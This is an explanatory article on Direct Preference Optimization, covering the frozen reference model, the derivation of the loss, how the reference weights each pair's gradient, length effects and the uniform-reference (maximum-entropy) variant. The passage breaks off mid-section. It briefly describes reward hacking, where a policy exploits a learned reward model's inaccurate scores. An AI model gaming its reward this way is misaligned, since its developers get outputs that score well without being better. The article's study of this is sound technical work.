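# The reference model in Direct Preference Optimization, and what the loss becomes when the reference is uniform

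## Preference training and why it uses a frozen model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training uses two copies of the model. The policy is updated during training, while the reference model stays frozen. The loss scores each response by how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference does. Running the second model takes extra memory and computing time, and its benefit is not obvious. DPO inherited the reference from the older procedure, where it had a clear purpose.

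### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these steps:

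π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y is a response of T tokens. If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. For a response of several hundred tokens, this product is inconveniently small, so practitioners use the response log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the three-token response has a log-probability of about −2.3 nats.

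No token has a probability above 1, so its log-probability is at most zero, and adding tokens almost always lowers the sum. Length can easily outweigh everything else. For example, a response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of −13.9 nats, while a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of −21.1 nats. The longer response is more than a thousand times less probable, even though each of its tokens is much more predictable. Any loss that compares raw log-probabilities depends on length in the same way.

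### From imitation to comparison

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can only predict the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such a model continues a prompt when a user would want an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer instead. Developers collect prompts x with good example responses y and adjust the model to minimise −log π(y|x) over the examples, which makes those responses more probable and produces the SFT model.

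Training a model to imitate an example response doesn't teach it which other responses are bad. Good examples are also hard to write, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to produce an expert one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, reports another limit. The team had already fine-tuned their model on a large set of worked reasoning, and further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model, made it worse. The same kind of text became useful again when they paired each response with a poorer one from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, because the model could still learn from the contrast between the two.

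A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). In the original recipe, the SFT model generates two responses and human labellers pick the better one. Developers now often use models for both jobs. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes training on a fixed set of pairs built from the output of 24 models. Another model scored each response from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, the response with the highest average score became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. Pairs built this way may contain no response that the model being trained would have written.

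To learn from pairs one needs a rule that connects quality with choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. Only the difference counts: rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0, and one could add any number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt without changing a single prediction.

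The Bradley-Terry model is a strong simplification. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, but real labellers may not. It also gives each response a single score for all labellers. Liu and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of ordinary DPO, because it combines conflicting preferences into an average that favours the majority. DPO uses the same preference model as the older procedure, so it has both problems too.

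### Reward minus a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the chosen response gets the higher reward. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is one point higher than the rejected response's, and 1.31 when it is one point lower.

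The pairs have then done their work. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy's goal has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E runs over prompts and over the responses that the policy π_θ itself generates. The frozen SFT model serves as π_ref, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. The distance measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's responses of the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

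KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

It is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt had only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A policy that swaps these numbers has a divergence of 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2) = −0.277 + 1.109 = 0.832 nats. Now let the reward be 0 for A and 1 for B, and compare four policies:

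| Policy's probability of B | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as reference) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.223 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.832 | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.609 | −0.61 | 0.84 |

At β = 1 the even split is the best of the four, because any further gain in reward is smaller than the divergence it adds. At β = 0.1 the best of them puts everything on B. The reference matters as much as β does. If it had given B a probability of one in a million, moving entirely to B would have produced a divergence of 13.8 nats instead of 1.6. The penalty is therefore much larger for moving probability to responses the SFT model was unlikely to produce than for shifting it among responses that model might well have produced.

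Summing over all possible responses is infeasible with a real model, so the trainer estimates the penalty from samples. It subtracts β · (log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each response that the policy generates. RLHF needs the frozen model to compute this quantity.

### Why penalise divergence at all

Rafailov and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, maintains diversity in the policy's outputs, and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers.

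Developers fit the reward model to responses from the SFT model or something like it, so its scores on very different text are extrapolations and may be inaccurate. An algorithm that searches for high scores will tend to find text that the reward model scores too highly. This is usually called reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues list it among the persistent difficulties of the reinforcement learning stage.

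The penalty helps preserve diversity in the model's responses. Without it, the expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring response. If A earned 0.99 and B earned 1.00, the optimal model would never produce A. With the penalty, two responses with nearly equal rewards keep nearly the same relative probabilities they had in the reference, unless β is very small.

Another common claim is that the penalty preserves the model's ability to write. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical overview, states that the KL term stabilises training and preserves pretrained capabilities. This is not quite the same as the three reasons above, because a model can lose variety without losing language ability. A policy that has collapsed onto one answer per prompt may still write that answer in faultless English. Anyone thinking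 of dropping the reference will probably worry more about losing language ability, and the three reasons do not settle whether that would happen.

The case for a penalty also depends on where the reward comes from. When a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, there is no learned reward model to exploit, though collapse is still possible. Xu and colleagues ran experiments of this kind without a KL penalty, using 200 steps of reinforcement learning per run, and scores on held-out mathematics problems still improved. This is evidence that short runs can work without a penalty, but because they did not run the same experiments with one, it is little evidence of what a penalty would have added.

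### What DPO changed

RLHF with PPO needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic (which estimates how much reward to expect), and the policy has to generate new responses throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues used the closed-form solution of the penalised objective to turn the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model into a loss for the policy itself. Training becomes a classification problem on a fixed set of pairs. It still needs the frozen reference, but no separate reward model, critic or newly generated responses. The paper's experiments covered sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

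Developers have since used DPO on much larger models. Xu and colleagues applied it to one with 70 billion parameters, although *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still lists larger-scale testing as an open matter. DPO is usually one of several training stages. Ettinger and colleagues train their Olmo 3 Think models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. At 7 billion parameters, the DPO stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 57.6 to 62.7, but lowered the score by two points on MATH, an easier set where the model was already above 94.

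Several developers have moved to online DPO, in which the current policy generates the responses during training and a judge or reward model ranks them. This makes training more complicated than in the original method. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI uses online DPO after SFT for its small instruction-following models and as the last step for the reasoning versions, and found it significantly better than DPO on fixed pairs. Xu and colleagues found that online DPO alone worked for their 8-billion-parameter model but led to short, brittle responses at 70 billion, so they put a round of ordinary DPO before it. Preference training as a whole raised the average on their development benchmarks by 5.5 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also describes an online DPO stage, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes APO, a related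 loss that also measures the policy against a reference model.

RLHF is still used alongside DPO. Nvidia used it for the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), with a reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that RLHF was the main method for training the model that teaches the others chat behaviour. DPO is also available to people who don't train their own models. For example, the experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) include DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

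DPO training requires a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model whenever it is available, as RLHF did, but only part of RLHF's justification applies to DPO. RLHF penalized the policy for moving away from the reference partly to keep it where the reward model is accurate, and DPO on fixed pairs has no separate reward model. Some later methods use no reference at all. These differences raise the questions of what the reference should be and whether one can omit it.

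## Deriving the loss and seeing what cancels

The DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective by algebra. Rafailov and colleagues derive the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, solve for the reward, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model. This substitution cancels an intractable normalising term exactly. The reference log-probabilities remain in the loss, where they combine into one constant for each pair, which is easy to confuse with the cancellation of the normaliser.

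### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt x, writing the KL divergence out as an average gives the objective

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the responses y come from π itself. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

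minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression it is divided by. The trouble is that the expression is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not generally add up to 1. Dividing by their sum fixes that. The sum is the normaliser, also called the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

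and the distribution that results is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In these terms, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The normaliser Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference and the reward, but not on π, so only the KL divergence affects which policy is best. It reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

The formula multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example with two possible responses, A and B, the reference gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 1, Z is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 2.718 = 1.344, and the best policy gives B a probability of 0.544/1.344 = 0.405. This policy's objective is 0.295, slightly better than the 0.28 of the even split. At β = 0.1, the multiplier for B is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and B gets 99.98% of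 the probability.

### Solving for the reward

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for π*. DPO uses the same formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

In the two-response example at β = 1, the log-ratio for B is ln(0.405/0.2) = 0.705 and the one for A is ln(0.595/0.8) = −0.295. Adding ln Z = 0.295 to both recovers the original rewards, 1 for B and 0 for A.

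With a real model, nobody can calculate Z(x). A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different responses of three tokens, and the sum covers responses of every length. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. Fortunately, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

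The term β · log Z(x) occurs in both rewards, so it drops out of the difference. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation that this works because both responses share the same prompt. Different prompts have different normalisers, so the log-ratio alone is not enough to compare responses to different prompts.

The last step is to replace π*, which nobody has, with the policy π_θ. The trainer adjusts the policy until the choices it implies match the labels as well as possible. For one pair, the loss is

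L = −log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward, β · log(π_θ/π_ref), in place of a separate network's output. A DPO run therefore fits a reward model. It needs no reinforcement learning afterwards because π_θ is already the best policy for the implicit reward it defines.

### The reference becomes one constant per pair

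Grouping the policy's terms together and the reference's terms together gives a more revealing form:

L = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

Δ_θ = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)

Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) groups the terms in the same way. So does the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, which subtracts the reference margin from the policy margin. The loss therefore uses only one number from the reference for each pair, and that number stays constant because neither the frozen model nor the pair changes during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls it a constant offset for each example.

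The normaliser cancels for every pair of responses and every reference. Δ_ref is zero only when the reference gives both responses the same probability. A uniform reference does this for every pair, but a real language model would do it only by coincidence.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the best policy in terms of these margins. In the present notation, its margin is

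Δ* = Δ_ref + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

The optimal policy's log-probability margin between two responses equals the reference's margin plus the difference in the responses' rewards divided by β. A one-point lead in reward adds 10 nats to the margin at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 1.

Real training data contain labels instead of rewards. If three quarters of labellers choose one response, the average loss is lowest where σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) = 0.75, which at β = 0.1 means a margin 11 nats above the reference's. Most datasets, however, have only one label for each pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so β alone does not stop the policy from moving. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and others on this tendency of implicit rewards to grow without limit. In practice, the learning rate, the number of steps and training on other pairs also affect the final margin.

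Yang and colleagues also argue that the derivation tacitly assumes that the best policy under the RLHF objective gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The algebra does not need this assumption. Bradley-Terry requires the chosen response to have the higher reward if most people prefer it, but the formula for Δ* holds whether Δ* is positive or negative. They are right, though, that DPO trains the policy to improve on the reference's margin, not necessarily to make its own margin positive. This matters most for pairs that the reference ranks wrongly.

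### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows how the constant affects training. Let u = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The derivative of u with respect to the policy's parameters is β times the gradient of Δ_θ, because Δ_ref does not depend on those parameters. Multiplying the two gives

∇L = −β · σ( −β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

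A gradient-descent step moves the parameters against this gradient, in the direction of the bracket, which raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The bracket contains only the policy, and the reference appears in the gradient weight, σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). For a given policy and pair, changing the reference therefore changes the length of the step but not its direction.

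The gradient in the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper has the two responses swapped inside the sigmoid. Taken literally, it would give the most weight to pairs the policy already handles well. The gradient in the main text is correct.

At β = 0.1, the weight and the loss change as follows when the policy's margin moves away from the reference's:

| Δ_θ − Δ_ref (nats) | Gradient weight | Loss |
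|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair has the most weight in the gradient when the policy's margin has fallen far below the reference's, and its weight approaches 0 as the policy's margin rises far above it. In a standard run, the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every pair starts with a margin difference of 0 and a weight of 0.5.

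*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference as a "data weight adjuster". If the policy's margin on a pair is 5 nats, the pair's weight is 0.38 when the reference margin is 0, 0.50 when it is 5, and 0.73 when it is 15. When the reference strongly favours the chosen response, the policy needs a larger margin to bring the weight down to the same level, so the pair keeps its influence for longer.

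The reference leaves the gradient's direction unchanged only for a single pair. A training step adds up the gradients of many pairs, so changing their weights can change the direction of the sum. If one pair pushes the policy towards shorter answers and another towards more detail, a reference that gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.2 will produce a different model from one that gives them 0.2 and 0.7. Over thousands of steps, the reference can have a large effect on the trained model.

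*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* also claims that a pair the reference ranks wrongly has a weaker gradient, which makes the ranking harder to reverse. This is true when comparing pairs at the same policy margin, but not at the start of a standard run, when the policy and reference margins are equal and cancel, giving every pair a weight of 0.5. The wrong ranking becomes harder to reverse later, because the pair's weight falls as the policy margin improves and may be very small before that margin reaches zero.

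### One pair before and after training

Suppose the chosen response has 60 tokens and a reference log-probability of −90, and the rejected response has 20 tokens and a reference log-probability of −24. The reference margin is then −66 nats, so the chosen response is about 5 × 10²⁸ times less probable than the rejected one under the reference model.

Most of this gap comes from length. The rejected response averages −1.2 nats per token. At that rate, the chosen response's 60 tokens would total −72, which accounts for 48 of the 66 nats. The remaining 18 come from the chosen response's less predictable words, which average −1.5 nats per token. Neither part of the gap has much to do with which response is better.

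At the start of training, the policy gives both responses the same log-probabilities as the reference. Both implicit rewards are 0, the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 and the gradient weight is 0.5. The huge gap in probability has no effect. Suppose training then brings the two log-probabilities to −85 and −26, with β = 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −90 | −24 | −66 |
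| Policy log-probability | −85 | −26 | −59 |
| Change | +5 | −2 | +7 |
| Implicit reward | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 |

The loss is now −log σ(0.7) = 0.403 and the weight is 0.33. The policy ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, but the chosen response is still about 4 × 10²⁵ times less probable than the rejected one. Its average log-probability per token is also lower (−1.42 nats against −1.30). The two rankings can differ because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, not the probability itself.

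To make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one, the policy would have to raise their log-probability difference by 66 nats over the reference. By the formula for Δ*, this is optimal at β = 0.1 only if the chosen response's reward is more than 6.6 points higher, which in the Bradley-Terry model means that over 99.8% of people prefer it. A 60-token answer can be clearly better than a 20-token one without such a majority, and it is not an error for the model to still give the longer answer's exact wording a far lower probability.

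This situation is common in trained models. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with β = 0.1 and tested them on held-out pairs. The implicit reward was higher for the chosen response in 71.8% of pairs for one model and 77.3% for the other, but the policy's own probability was higher in only 49.5% and 46.2%. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduces a reference-free method, found a similar mismatch using the average log-probability per token. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had the lower average in almost half.

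The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable. If both responses in the example lost another 10 nats, ending at −95 and −36, the implicit rewards would be −0.5 and −1.2. The difference would still be 0.7 and the loss 0.403. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The paper treats this as a consequence of eliminating Z(x), and concludes that the pairs may not determine the best policy and that the KL penalty becomes ineffective. Since the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, whatever the two responses lose goes to others, which may be text that no labeller saw. In a full dataset, the many other pairs limit such shifts but do not rule them out.

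### How much of the length effect disappears

Like the response log-probability, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = β · Σ_t log( π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) )

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Each token contributes only the change in its log-probability. Suppose a response contains a rare chemical name to which both models give a probability of 1 in 10,000. This lowers the response log-probability by 9.2 nats but contributes nothing to the implicit reward. If training doubles the probability to 1 in 5,000, the name contributes 0.69 nats before multiplication by β, exactly as much as a common word whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Extra tokens work the same way. Forty tokens that the policy and the reference find equally predictable add nothing.

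At the start of training, the subtraction removes all the effects of length and rare wording. Later it removes only the part that the two models share. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats, a 60-token response gains 6 nats and a 20-token response gains 2. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives this length effect as the reason for averaging the log-ratio over the tokens while keeping the reference. It sets β to 5, which for a 50-token response has the same effect as β = 0.1 on the sum. With averaging, the chosen response in the example pair gains 0.083 nats per token and the rejected one loses 0.1, so the change on the short response counts for more even though its total is smaller.

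Meng and colleagues measured how much the subtraction helps. On held-out responses, they computed the rank correlation between length and the average log-probability per token under the trained policy. A high value suggests that the policy has learned to inflate the token probabilities of long responses. The correlation was 0.82 without a reference or any correction for length, 0.59 with DPO, and 0.34 with their own method, which divides by length. These figures come from one training set-up and describe the policy's probabilities, not the implicit reward.

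*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) examined the implicit reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue and on summarisation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on responses the trained policy wrote. The DPO models also wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, although the chosen responses averaged only 5% longer than the rejected ones in one dataset and 8% in the other.

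Part of the explanation may be that longer responses collect more implicit reward on average, whatever their quality, when the policy generates the text. The expected log-ratio at each token is then a KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. With an average of 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.1, a 200-token response would get a reward of 1 and a 400-token response a reward of 2. *LaSeR* (2025) reports that the implicit reward rose with the number of tokens in each of 32 solutions to a competition mathematics problem, all written by a model trained with reinforcement learning and scored against its base model. One problem is a small sample, but the KL argument is a reason to expect the same elsewhere. The baseline works well for comparing responses from a fixed dataset, but much less well for scoring what the trained policy writes.

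Park and colleagues derive their remedy the same way, after subtracting a penalty of α per token from the reward in the original objective. This adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the sigmoid, where |y| is the number of tokens. Like Δ_ref, this term is constant for each pair and changes only the gradient weight. In the example pair, α = 0.01 adds 0.4 and lowers the starting weight from 0.50 to 0.40, just as lowering the reference margin by 4 nats would.

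### Whether this form of reward is general enough

RLHF can use any reward function that its reward model can represent, while DPO allows only rewards of the form β · log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that this restriction costs nothing in principle. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

For example, adding three points to the reward of every response to a prompt gives an equivalent reward function. The shift doesn't change the predicted choices. It doesn't change the best policy either, because the extra factor exp(3/β) multiplies both each response's term and Z(x), and so cancels. Equivalent reward functions form a class, and neither the preference data nor the RLHF objective gives a reason to choose one member over another.

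By the DPO paper's theorem, every such class contains a reward function of the form β · log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any member r gives β · log(π*/π_ref), where π* is the best policy for r. In the two-response example at β = 1, the rewards 0 and 1 become −0.295 and 0.705.

They also prove that each class contains only one such reward function. If two policies π and π′ gave equivalent implicit rewards, π′ would equal π multiplied by exp(f(x)/β), which is the same for every response to x. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so this factor must be 1 and the policies must be identical. DPO in effect picks the member of each class whose normaliser is 1.

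The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference gives every response a probability above zero. Language models meet the second condition because they assign every token a positive probability. If the reference gave a response zero probability, π* would too, no matter how high the reward, and the log-ratio would be undefined.

The proof also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which no real network can do. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) drops this assumption in small artificial problems where the policy has only a few parameters. In one, DPO can express only a constant reward and returns the reference unchanged, while RLHF fits a richer reward model and reaches a better policy. In another, DPO reaches the better policy. These examples prove that either method can outperform the other, but they don't show how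 often or by how much this happens with large models. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a finite set of pairs is enough to find the right reward.

The theorem holds for any reference that gives every response some probability, including a uniform one, so it is no reason to prefer the SFT model as the reference. The choice of reference does affect which policy corresponds to a given reward. With β = 1 and rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, the reference that gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 leads to a policy that produces B 40% of the time. A reference that gives them equal probability leads to one that produces B 73% of the time.

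## Replacing the reference with a uniform distribution

The most direct way to do without a reference model is to set the reference margin Δ_ref to 0 for every pair. This turns DPO into the bare likelihood-ranking loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ_θ) = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) )

If the reference gives every response the same probability, the two reference terms in the DPO loss cancel, so the trainer doesn't have to store or run a second model. Some training software offers this as a setting. The AI chip maker Cerebras, for example, includes a "reference_free" option in its DPO loss and documents it as an implicit reference model that assigns equal probability to all responses. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) bases its method for training translation models, CPO, on the same loss to save memory and time.

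For a single pair, the gradient has the same direction as in DPO, but its weight becomes σ(−βΔ_θ). The margin that minimizes the loss changes more. If three quarters of labellers prefer one response and β = 0.1, this margin is 11 nats above the reference margin under DPO, but 11 nats above zero under the bare loss. In the earlier example, a 60-token chosen response and a 20-token rejected one had a reference margin of −66 nats, so the minimizing margin would be −55 nats under DPO and +11 under the bare loss. Minimizing the bare loss therefore requires the full 60-token response to become more probable than the full 20-token one.

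### Reward plus entropy

The bare loss has its own derivation from a reward objective. Suppose a prompt has N possible responses and the reference U gives each of them a probability of 1/N. The KL penalty then simplifies:

KL(π ‖ U) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( N · π(y|x) ) = log N − H(π)

where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x) is the entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 if one response has all of it and log N if all responses are equally likely. Since log N does not depend on the policy, the RLHF objective becomes

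maximise E[r(x, y)] + β · H(π)

This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which researchers studied long before language models. In the example where responses A and B have rewards of 0 and 1, with β = 1, an even split scores 0.5 in expected reward plus 0.693 in entropy, for a total of 1.193. Always choosing B scores 1. The best policy chooses B with probability 0.731 and scores 1.313.

In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues prove that this objective leads to the bare loss. The proof follows the derivation of DPO step by step, with the reference probabilities left out. The best policy is

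π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x, y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives r = β log π* + β log Z(x). The β log Z(x) term cancels when the rewards of the two responses in a pair are subtracted, as in DPO, and replacing π* with π_θ gives the bare loss. The paper also proves the counterpart of the DPO paper's theorem on equivalent rewards.

With a uniform reference, the best policy depends only on the reward. At β = 1, the ratio of its probabilities for two responses equals the odds that labellers prefer the first to the second. If 75% of labellers prefer one response to another, the policy is therefore three times as likely to produce it. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

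Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, repeat the derivation to give a theoretical basis to SimPO, the reference-free method that divides log-probabilities by length. Their loss has no reference because the objective they start from has none. They write that reference-free optimisation arises because the normaliser cancels, which isn't quite right, since the normaliser cancels with any reference.

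### What the reference does to improbable text

The difference between the two objectives is easiest to see with a response that the SFT model would almost never write. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one of them garbled, and that the garbled one has as high a reward as the good one:

| Response | Reference probability | r/β | Best policy with this reference | Best policy with a uniform reference |
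|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 1 | 80.3% | 42.2% |
| Fluent but poor | 0.3999 | 0 | 19.7% | 15.5% |
| Garbled | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01% | 42.2% |

The SFT model assigns the garbled response a probability of only 0.0001, so with that model as the reference, the response stays unlikely despite its high reward. If the reference is uniform instead, the garbled response is as probable as the good one.

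A correct reward function would give garbled text a lower score. But labellers seldom see such text, so its reward is extrapolated from other responses. For the garbled response to be as rare under the uniform reference as it is under the SFT model, its r/β would have to be about 8.6 lower than the good response's. At β = 0.1, that is a reward difference of only 0.86 points, which a reasonable reward function could easily produce for a single response.

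The number of garbled responses is a much bigger problem. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, which is about e¹⁰³⁷. Almost all of them are noise, but suppose generously that e¹⁵⁰ are good answers. For the good answers to get even half the probability under the uniform reference, their r/β must be 887 higher than the noise's. At β = 0.1, this is a lead of about 89 reward points. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 5 points already means that 99.3% of people prefer the better response, so no realistic set of comparisons could establish a lead of 89.

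An ordinary reference avoids this difficulty because its probabilities sum to 1 over all strings. If the SFT model assigns noisy strings a total probability of 0.0001, the number of those strings has no further effect on the best policy.

Lowering β and using a uniform reference both weaken the reference's influence, but they can lead to different policies. Cerebras's documentation describes the reference as ignored when β approaches 0. This is true of the best policy only when the rewards differ. When responses have equal rewards, the reference still affects how probability is divided between them. If the rewards in the table are 1, 0 and 1 and β falls to 0.1, the policy with the SFT reference gives the good response 99.98% and the garbled one 0.02%, while the policy with the uniform reference gives them half each.

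Models trained with the bare loss don't simply become noise generators, because the loss is computed only on the responses in the training pairs, not over all strings, and the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. Gradient steps on those pairs change the probability of noise only indirectly. Training may therefore never come near the optimum that the entropy term describes.

Liu and colleagues got their best result with the bare loss at β = 100, against 0.01 for DPO, and suggest that the higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. However, the optimal policy at β = 100 would be almost pure noise. A more likely explanation is that a large β also makes a pair stop influencing the policy soon after the policy ranks it correctly. At β = 100, the gradient weight falls to 0.007 once the chosen response's log-probability is 0.05 nats higher than the rejected one's. At β = 0.1, the gap must reach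 50 nats for the weight to fall that far.

A reference can also give garbled text a very low probability without taking the prompt into account. Liu and colleagues derive a loss from the probability of the prompt given the response, p(x|y), which by Bayes' theorem is proportional to π_θ(y|x)/p(y). This is DPO with p(y) as the reference, where p(y) is the probability that a frozen language model gives the response without its prompt. Such a reference would still make garbled text very unlikely, but it would not favour responses that suit the prompt. The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues counts this loss as reference-free, although it needs a frozen model to compute p(y).

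### Uniform over responses or over tokens

"Uniform" can mean two things, which lead to very different losses. The bare loss uses a distribution that is uniform over responses. Strictly speaking, no such distribution exists if responses can be of any length, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity.

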